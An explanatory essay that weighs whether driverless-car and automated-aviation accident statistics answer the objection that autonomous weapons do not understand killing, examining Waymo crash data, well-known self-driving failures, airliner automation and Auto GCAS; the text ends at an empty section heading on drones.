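# Autonomous Weapons: Can Accident Statistics Answer the Objection That Machines Do Not Understand Killing?

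## What are the two arguments?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed rules for such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to continue for another two years, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. There is also a philosophical dispute about the weapons. Defenders point to driverless cars and automated aircraft, which they believe have fewer accidents than human operators, and infer that machines could also make better decisions about whom to attack. Critics answer that a machine does not understand killing, whatever its safety record.

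Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American arms company Anduril, made the defenders' case by comparing autonomous weapons with land mines. Answering questions after a TED talk in 2025, he said that there was "no moral high ground" in making a mine that cannot tell "a school bus full of children" from "Russian armor". Afifi-Sabet quotes the remark in full in *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*. Luckey has a commercial interest, since Anduril developed an autonomous fighter jet for the US Air Force, which he described in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026). That does not make him wrong, but his comparison sets a low standard, because a mine explodes under whatever sets it off and almost any sensor would improve on it. Whether a machine should replace a soldier depends on how it compares with the soldier.

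An American official made that harder comparison at the UN talks in 2026, saying that "human judgment and control in armed conflict are often flawed, even when legally compliant," according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took the other side in a speech in Geneva. He said that "some decisions must remain forever human" and called the idea of robots taking human lives "morally repugnant". He made no prediction in either remark about how often robots would hit the wrong person.

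Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, also wants people to decide. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made during a firefight in the Khowst mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The story would support the American official's argument equally well, since human judgement failed even with radio intercepts and soldiers' reports to guide it. Ramos grants that software able to flag contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. But he argues that "AI computes; it does not judge," so he would let such software inform the decision but not make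 it.

### Which weapons are in dispute

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in nearly the terms used above, as weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention" once activated. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the American categories depend on the human operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. The chair of the UN expert group used a similar definition in a draft of June 2026, and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) identifies the capacity to select a target without human intervention as its core. The person who switches on such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

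A remotely piloted aircraft differs from an autonomous weapon because a person flies it from elsewhere and can make every decision about targets and force. The Pentagon calls a missile that steers itself after launch semi-autonomous if a person chose the target. The boundary is not always clear, because a semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the Pentagon interprets that phrase. If an officer picks a column of tanks and the drone picks which tank to attack, people could disagree about whether the officer or the drone selected the target.

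Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, because a person approves each strike, however brief the review. Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the Gaza war, but people authorised the strikes, often after about twenty seconds on each target, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

In a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, operators programmed a drone to fly towards a petrol station, and software on board, rather than a person, then chose the object to hit, most likely some propane tanks. The drone missed them and exploded nearby, and the attack killed three civilians. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack, notes that earlier AI-assisted drones generally left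 the choice of target to a person and used software for the final approach.

### The rules that apply to them

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules matter most in this dispute.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Ramos gives the example of a figure in a second-storey window who could be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. A soldier may shoot only in the second case. Mistaking the person with the laundry for a gunman is a false positive, which here means wrongly classifying a person or object as a lawful target.

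Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. An army may destroy an ammunition lorry on an empty road. If the same lorry is outside a crowded school, the attack may be unlawful, even though the lorry is still a military objective. The army has identified the target correctly, but it must still weigh the expected harm to the children against the advantage of destroying the ammunition, and a more accurate camera would not settle that judgment.

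The law also protects combatants who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel, who heads the unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities at the International Committee of the Red Cross, raising this case. A rifleman who is a lawful target stops being one when he drops his rifle and raises his hands, even though he wears the same uniform. A weapon activated an hour earlier has to detect the change, because the person who activated it may not be watching.

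### The accident-statistics argument

The argument from road safety to autonomous weapons has been in print for more than a decade. Reason's *Let Slip the Robots of War*, an article from about 2015, observed that self-driving cars might cut the toll of traffic accidents by as much as 90 percent even though they have no conscience, and suggested that robots in war could bring a comparable benefit. It drew on two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who held that the ability to behave "in a certain way and to a specified level of performance" is what matters morally. It also cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that fear, panic and vengeance drive soldiers to atrocities, and that a robot with no overriding urge to preserve itself could hold its fire when in doubt.

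Set out in steps, the accident-statistics argument runs as follows:

1. Machines have fewer accidents than human operators in driving and flying.
2. The advantages that explain this record (constant attention, speed, freedom from fear and anger) apply in combat as well.
3. What matters, in settling who or what should make lethal decisions, is the number of wrongful deaths.
4. Therefore machines should make lethal decisions wherever they would cause fewer wrongful deaths than people.

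Premise 1 is a claim about accident records that readers can check against the figures for cars and aircraft. Premise 2 is a forecast. Attention and quick reactions plausibly reduce crashes, but freedom from vengeance is Arkin's point about soldiers, and crash figures give it little support. Arkin said only that robots would "potentially" behave more ethically than soldiers. Anderson and Waxman conceded that the systems of their day were very far from applying distinction and proportionality reliably, but saw no fundamental barrier to getting there step by step.

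Premise 3, by contrast, is a moral claim, and no amount of data could establish it. Without this premise, the argument would show at most that machines would make fewer mistakes. The argument would still need a further reason for giving them the decision.

Both sides tend to overstate the conclusion, which requires only that machines do better than the human benchmark, the rate of human error under comparable conditions. One dreadful mistake by a machine does not refute it, any more than the error in Khowst proves that officers should never give orders to fire. It also applies only "wherever" machines do better, which might be at sea and not in a city. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. He objects to their use in close combat on the ground, against enemies who hide among civilians.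 A careful defender of the weapons could agree with him about the ocean and wait for evidence before taking a position on ground combat.

### What "machines do not understand" can mean

Critics who say that machines do not understand killing may mean that machines lack situational judgement, the ability to tell what is going on and what response it calls for. They may instead mean that machines lack moral understanding, a grasp of why a fact, such as a person's surrender, counts for or against killing.

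The argument about situational judgement is that machines will make mistakes. Ramos imagines a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He writes that soldiers infer intent and weigh social cues, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) similarly argues that a system used in policing may fail to interpret tone of voice and facial expression together, and so may misjudge whether a threat is real. Some critics claim only that machines are not good enough yet. The AI company Anthropic, for example, said that its model Claude was not reliable enough for life-and-death decisions. Ramos goes further and holds that AI "structurally cannot" replace a human being in close combat. His claim is harder to test, but it is still a prediction about how well machines will perform.

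This is an objection to premise 2. A critic can accept every crash statistic, and even agree that only wrongful deaths matter, while denying that machines that do well on the motorway will also do well in a street full of rubble and frightened people. If the machines do well there too, the critic should drop the objection.

The objection that machines lack moral understanding covers lawful killings as well as wrongful ones, and would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Suppose a soldier throws down his rifle and raises his hands. A weapon that misclassifies him as an active fighter and shoots him has failed in situational judgement. A better weapon might recognise surrender more reliably than any infantryman and hold its fire, but it would do so because a value in its software had crossed a threshold. On the critics' view, it would not grasp why a man who has given up should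 live, or what is at stake when it lawfully kills his comrade, who has not surrendered.

Human Rights Watch also makes this objection, and keeps it separate from the first. It argues that machines lack the capacity "to understand or respect the true value of a human life", and that the affront to human dignity would remain even if better technology overcame the difficulties of assessing a target. This is an objection to premise 3, because if it matters how a decision to kill comes about, counting wrongful deaths leaves something out.

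Some arguments against premise 3 prove less than this. *수학적 살인* ("Mathematical Killing"), by the South Korean newspaper columnist 이, grants that autonomous weapons do not massacre civilians out of fear or revenge, but denies that having fewer victims always makes their use ethical. The column argues that sacrificing one innocent person to save five is sound arithmetic, yet we do not think the arithmetic justifies the death. That is a good reason to doubt that only the number of victims matters. But a human officer who sacrificed the one would act just as wrongly, so the example does not show that a machine's lack of understanding adds a further wrong.

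The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller disputes both complaints. Heller (2023) separates consequentialist critiques, which concern results, from deontological ones, which object to the act itself. He counts as consequentialist the claim that machines will never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. This is a prediction of error phrased in terms of understanding, which helps explain why people confuse the two complaints. His general charge is that critics compare machines with an idealised human who perceives accurately and understands rationally. That is a serious charge against anyone who predicts that machines will err more than soldiers do. It has less force against the complaint about moral understanding, since a soldier who often misreads a situation can still know why surrender matters.

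Heller separately argues that this complaint treats the machine as more human than it is, because it assumes that a weapon "decides" to kill in something like the way a person does. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that the critic need not assume this. They object to a machine taking over a role that people have until now understood to rest on human judgement. On their account, the problem is the absence of a human decision, so the objection would stand even if the machine decided nothing.

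Better performance can therefore answer only the complaint about situational judgement. If trials showed that machines shot half as many surrendering soldiers as troops did under the same conditions, a critic who had predicted more such deaths would have been wrong. A critic concerned with moral understanding could have accepted that figure from the start and still objected. To answer that critic, a defender needs a moral argument, for instance that the lack of understanding wrongs nobody, or that it matters less than the lives saved. Anderson and Waxman argue that a ban risks forgoing weapons that would do less harm to civilians near the fighting. If machines really would kill fewer civilians by mistake, insisting on a human decision means accepting that some civilians will die who would otherwise have lived.

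## Do driverless cars crash less often than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. The evidence for driverless cars in general is much thinner, because Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the only American operator that publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Premise 1 of the accident-statistics argument is about machines, but the driving evidence for it comes mostly from one company's taxis. Whether their record has any bearing on weapons is a separate question.

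By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates on its safety pages that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The rates are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, or roughly 182 crashes over the whole distance instead of 1,023. The reduction is 95% for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone and 93% for crashes that injured a pedestrian.

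### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Raw crash counts are nearly useless for this comparison because the federal reporting order covers scrapes that human drivers would not report to the police. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) notes that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. In about 41% of the collisions that Waymo reports, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo therefore focuses on outcomes that people also tend to report, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

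Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by the share of its own driving that it does there. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison for either city.

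Police records also miss many crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. To correct for this, the recorded number is divided by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by nearly half, from about 2.56 to 3.77. The correction favours Waymo, and the company concedes that a national estimate may not fit its cities. Without the correction, Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The airbag comparison uses no correction, and the reduction there is also 82%.

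A fair comparison also needs the human rate in crashed vehicles per mile, because Waymo's rate is its own crashed cars divided by its own miles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. Dividing total crashes by total mileage therefore makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. For the United States in 2022, it gives 1.9 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.3 crashed vehicles.

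### Do other studies agree?

In a peer-reviewed Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues applied the method to 56.7 million driverless miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newest data show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of that kind, where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end collisions, the numbers were 88 and 169, a much smaller difference. One would expect this, because a careful driver can avoid running a red light but can do little about a car coming up fast from behind.

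The overall figure has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier Waymo study, covering only 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. The paper's own analysis compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA. This method does not use mileage, so it cannot produce a crash rate, but its results fit the reductions Waymo's researchers found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

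The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. The researchers compared Waymo's liability claims for property damage and injuries with human claim rates matched by postal code. According to Waymo, the first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims. A second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

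Waymo's advantage shrank very little when the larger study compared it only with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims. This helps answer a common complaint, made by critics whom Infobae cites, that it is unfair to compare new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. These critics think such a comparison mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking.

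The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that all companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents in which the automation was off, and incidents in which no real crash had occurred. They then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that this is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

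IIHS found 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes, the latter nearly matching Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but only for injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures do not contradict each other, but they show why a single percentage should not be quoted as the safety of a driverless car.

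*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of driverless cars in San Francisco with those of human Uber drivers. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate, but the rate for Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, was significantly higher. The distances were short, about one million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, but the comparison shows that removing the driver does not by itself make a car safer.

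Tesla's safety statistics are not comparable with Waymo's. The figures Tesla publishes for its customers' cars cover a system that a driver must supervise and can override, so they measure the software and the driver together. Tesla also compares these figures with national averages, while Waymo uses benchmarks matched to city and street type. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are a closer parallel, but IIHS found that only Waymo provides its driverless mileage. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that Tesla disclosed two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, while redacting almost everything important from its crash reports. Without the mileage, these counts cannot be converted into a crash rate.

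### Why deaths are harder to compare

Injury crashes happen often enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but deaths are too rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the American rates as 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock asked how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without killing anyone before we could be confident that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

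Suppose that a fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The chance that it completes any given mile without a death is

R = 1 − 0.0000000109 = 0.9999999891.

The chance that it completes n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a fleet this dangerous would get through with a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

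n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported more than 220 million through March, which implies a pace of up to 17 million miles a month, so Waymo probably passed 275 million in July. That distance might seem enough to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

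The calculation does not apply because it assumes that nobody has died, and at least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, according to the website Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour killed a 27-year-old man in San Francisco when it hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. In September 2025, according to a federal incident report cited in an Arizona newspaper article, *Data* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit him and drove off.

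Neither account suggests that the Waymo did anything wrong. A fair comparison still has to include both crashes, because the human death rate includes people who died in collisions with blameless drivers.

Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for fleets that have had deaths. With one death, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. With two deaths, it rises to about 578 million, more than twice the distance Waymo had driven by the end of June.

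The record can establish little so far. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have two deaths or fewer about 43% of the time by chance. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate covers freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles. It counts deaths per mile driven by everyone, whereas the Waymo tally counts deaths in any crash involving one of its cars.

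Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. It counts them among crashes with "serious injury or worse". Its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95%. This is strong evidence of a reduction in serious injuries, but both fatal crashes should be among the three, so the figure does not show a 95% reduction in deaths.

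Waymo also points to a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is some reason for optimism, although a company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than miles on the road. It is also plausible that a car that never speeds or drinks will kill fewer people, but road mileage will take a long time to settle the matter. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%. That would take more than forty years at Waymo's recent pace.

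### What the critics say about the averages

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. Outright distortion looks unlikely, because the company publishes downloadable data and IIHS reached a similar result for injuries in its own analysis. But IIHS also had to rely on mileage supplied by Waymo. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal system for collecting crash data was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks dashboards of aggregate figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

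Waymo also chooses where it drives. Its taxis operate on roads the company has already mapped, as analysts cited by Quartz point out, and in cities with little or no snow. The human benchmark comes from the same cities, so the comparison is still fair, but it doesn't show how the taxis would compare with human drivers in snow. The taxis and the benchmark are less well matched by time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo says it cannot adjust for this because its figures for human mileage are annual averages.

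The benchmark also includes people who drive while drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes and distraction to 10%. These drivers belong in the comparison if the question is how replacing ordinary driving with Waymo affects road safety. Comparing the cars with a sober and attentive driver is much harder. Waymo has modelled such a driver for other research, but it cannot calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

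When a Waymo encounters something unusual, it can contact a remote human agent, who provides information to help it interpret the scene. Waymo says an outside audit confirmed that this arrangement follows industry practice and that the cars count as autonomous. The crash rate is still real, but the cars achieved it with human help available, and people partly handled some of the situations most likely to confuse the software.

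Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, argued in a 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum that the software in driverless cars estimates probabilities, and that this does not amount to judgement under uncertainty. On her account, the cars are most likely to fail in situations unlike those they learned from, and it is hard to predict how they will fail. Unfamiliar situations make up a small part of ordinary driving, so low crash rates do not refute her claim, and testing it requires examining individual failures.

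### When a car misreads the situation

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching among these labels as she came closer. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would keep walking into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The person behind the wheel, who was there to intervene, was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce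 the impact. Such a driver might also have been unsure at first what was in the road, but would have seen that it was moving across.

Cruise's worst failure began in San Francisco in October 2023, when another driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. According to Understanding AI, the Cruise braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact. Her legs were in view of one of the cameras, but the software did not track them as part of a person. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

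A Waymo car has made roughly the opposite mistake, staying still when it should have moved. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car braked sharply but ran over his right foot at four miles per hour and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the vehicle off him. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers had probably studied the Cruise incident and may have made their cars more reluctant to move after a crash. Staying still is usually right, but a driver who heard the boy shouting would have rolled forward a foot or two. The safe action depends on where the person is in relation to the wheels, which Cruise's software also missed.

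A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 is harder to judge. A Waymo hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. The company says its software detected the child at once and slowed the car from 17 to 6 miles per hour before impact. It estimates that a human driver would have reacted later and hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, according to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*.

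That may well be right about reaction time. But children were on their way to school, a crossing guard was on duty, and the parked SUV hid part of the road. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child, And Now The NHTSA Is Involved* (2026) argues that a person would have known to expect erratic behaviour from children there and taken more care. Some people would have slowed down before any child came into view, but many others would not. A person doing 17 miles per hour would have hit the child harder than Waymo's car did.

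The cars' behaviour around school buses is harder to defend. When an American school bus stops, flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, other traffic must wait because children may be about to cross. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The car had evidently detected something large in its way, but it failed to act on what the lights and sign meant, which any licensed driver should know. The NTSB later opened its own investigation after reports of about 20 similar incidents in Austin, according to bzh.life.

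On freeways, the trouble has often been a change to the road. Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data*. In November, California barred the cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had driven into a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. That car presumably detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to pass them, but it treated them as obstacles. Almost any driver would have understood that the officers wanted everyone to stop. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so neither episode counts toward its injury rate.

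Incidents of this kind can stay out of the statistics even when someone gets hurt. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though the car was not qualified for freeway driving. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI reports that four vehicles got past safely before an SUV swerved around the Waymo and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if there was contact with its vehicle, because police records treat human drivers the same way. The comparison also leaves out freeways. The contact rule is even-handed, but it excludes a crash that a driver who understood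 where the car had stopped might have prevented.

In March 2026 a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting. The Verge Today (2026) points out that such delays rarely appear in the data that companies must report. Yet this delay could have mattered more to the people waiting for the ambulance than a dozen minor collisions.

Even so, the low crash rate is real. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24, another road user ran into it in some other way. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the other four. Waymo wrote the reports, so they may somewhat understate its share of the fault, but the proportions are consistent with the crash rates. Its cars avoid the ordinary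 errors that cause most injuries, such as failing to give way at a junction.

Driverless cars can therefore have a low average crash rate and still badly misread some situations. The average covers hundreds of millions of miles, most of them uneventful, so a car that is much better than people on those miles can be much worse in a few strange situations and still have a lower rate overall. Waymo's cars had about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If they had caused another hundred by misreading school buses and police roadblocks, the reduction would still have been about 72%.

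## Do automated aircraft crash less often than aircraft flown by people?

Airliners with more automation have fewer fatal accidents than airliners with less, but all of them carry pilots. For aircraft that fly with no pilot at all, the record is too short to support a comparison.

"Automated aircraft" can mean an aircraft whose software helps or overrides the pilot on board, a drone that someone flies from the ground, or an aircraft that flies itself. Only the last kind is closely comparable to driverless cars. Strictly speaking, premise 1 of the accident-statistics argument, that machines have fewer accidents than human operators, needs evidence about aircraft that fly themselves.

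### Airliners

Fatal accidents are now so rare that a single year's rate is a poor guide to the trend. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts three in about 35 million flights in 2025, so it uses ten-year averages. It covers Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers and sorts them into four generations by technology.

| Generation | In service from | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
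|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls, flight-envelope protection | 0.04 |

The rates for generations 3 and 4 cover the decade to 2025. The generation 1 rate dates from the early 1980s and the generation 2 rate from the late 2000s, when those aircraft were going out of service. Part of the fall in the rates therefore reflects changes in aviation as a whole, and Airbus also credits regulation, training and a stronger safety culture.

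In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. Software in those computers, called flight-envelope protection, keeps the aircraft within safe limits. If a frightened Airbus pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the software normally stops the nose from rising so far that the wing stalls and loses lift.

Most of the fall in the table occurred in aircraft without flight-envelope protection. The rate dropped by 2.31 between generation 1 and generation 3, and by another 0.10 in generation 4, so this software can explain at most about 4% of the total. Airbus credits much of the earlier improvement to equipment such as navigation displays and terrain warnings, which gave pilots better information but still relied on them to act on it. Even so, a generation 4 jet is about 70% less likely to have a fatal accident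 on a given flight than a generation 3 jet in the same decade, and flight-envelope protection may account for much of that difference.

The best evidence for the software comes from accidents it should prevent, those in which the pilot loses control in flight. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the rate of fatal accidents of this kind is 91% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3, with none in generation 4 over the past decade. Accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway fell by only 60%. If better training explained all of the improvement, one might expect the two reductions to be more alike.

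The 91% figure warrants caution because it compares whole service histories, and generation 3 did more of its flying in years when all airliners crashed more often. Airbus also has a commercial interest, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Because investigators had not yet established the cause, Airbus left out that year's deadliest crash, in which a Boeing 787 lost engine thrust after take-off and 260 people died. The 787 belongs to generation 4, so including the crash would raise that generation's overall rate a little.

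Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds that the fatal accident rate for the world's jets was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before. It does not compare airliners with and without pilots, because no airline flies passengers in large jets without pilots. A lower accident rate in newer aircraft is therefore evidence of how safely pilots can fly with better equipment.

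Automation can also make pilots worse at flying. In November 2026, an American safety committee for private and other non-airline flying warned that relying too much on the autopilot and losing the skill of flying by hand can contribute to fatal crashes. The warning concerned crashes in which a pilot flies an aircraft into the ground while it is still under control (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). Part of the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

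### Software that takes over a fighter

Tight turns in a fighter can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot pass out, and a terrain warning is useless to an unconscious pilot. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that a pilot who loses consciousness remains unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. A diving jet can hit the ground well before those 27 seconds are up.

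The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the aircraft during those seconds. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes how the US Air Force's version works on the F-16:

1. The software continuously predicts the path of the aircraft.
2. It compares that path with a profile of the ground ahead, drawn from elevation data stored on board.
3. At the instant the predicted path touches the profile, the software takes control. It rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.
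4. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot has control again.

The pilot can also override the system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The software acts at the last moment, which matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon tire of a system that kept pulling them up.

In May 2016 a trainee from an allied air force passed out while turning an F-16 over the American Southwest. His instructor, in another jet, called "recover" several times over the radio. The trainee told Thuloweit that he woke to see the ground coming up very fast and began to pull up. The software had already started to roll the aircraft upright.

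The latest official count of lives saved dates from 2022. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) quotes Colonel Matthew Crowell, then the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety, as saying that 15 people were alive because of the system. The article lists 11 F-16s and three F-22s. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the software with saving 12 pilots in 11 F-16s, so the total of 15 makes sense if one F-16 had two people on board.

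Other counts differ slightly. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. Cremedas reports that the company accepted only one of the three F-22 cases as a definite save. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the software. In two incidents over Nevada, the pilots regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete it. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* reports that the Safety Center still credited the software, because the pilots would have reacted too late without it.

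The rescues are strong evidence that the system prevents crashes, because these aircraft were seconds from the ground and in several cases the pilot was unconscious. But a tally of rescues doesn't give an accident rate, and it leaves out any pilots who crashed with the system installed. Air Combat Command also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. The US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. At present those aircraft only warn the pilot.

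Avoiding the ground suits software unusually well, because a stored map shows where the ground is and a pilot almost never has a reason to hit it. The pilot flies the rest of the time and decides where the jet should go and why, so Auto GCAS does not have to. The system makes pilots safer, but nobody has shown that it would fly an F-16 better than a conscious pilot.

### Drones with a pilot on the ground

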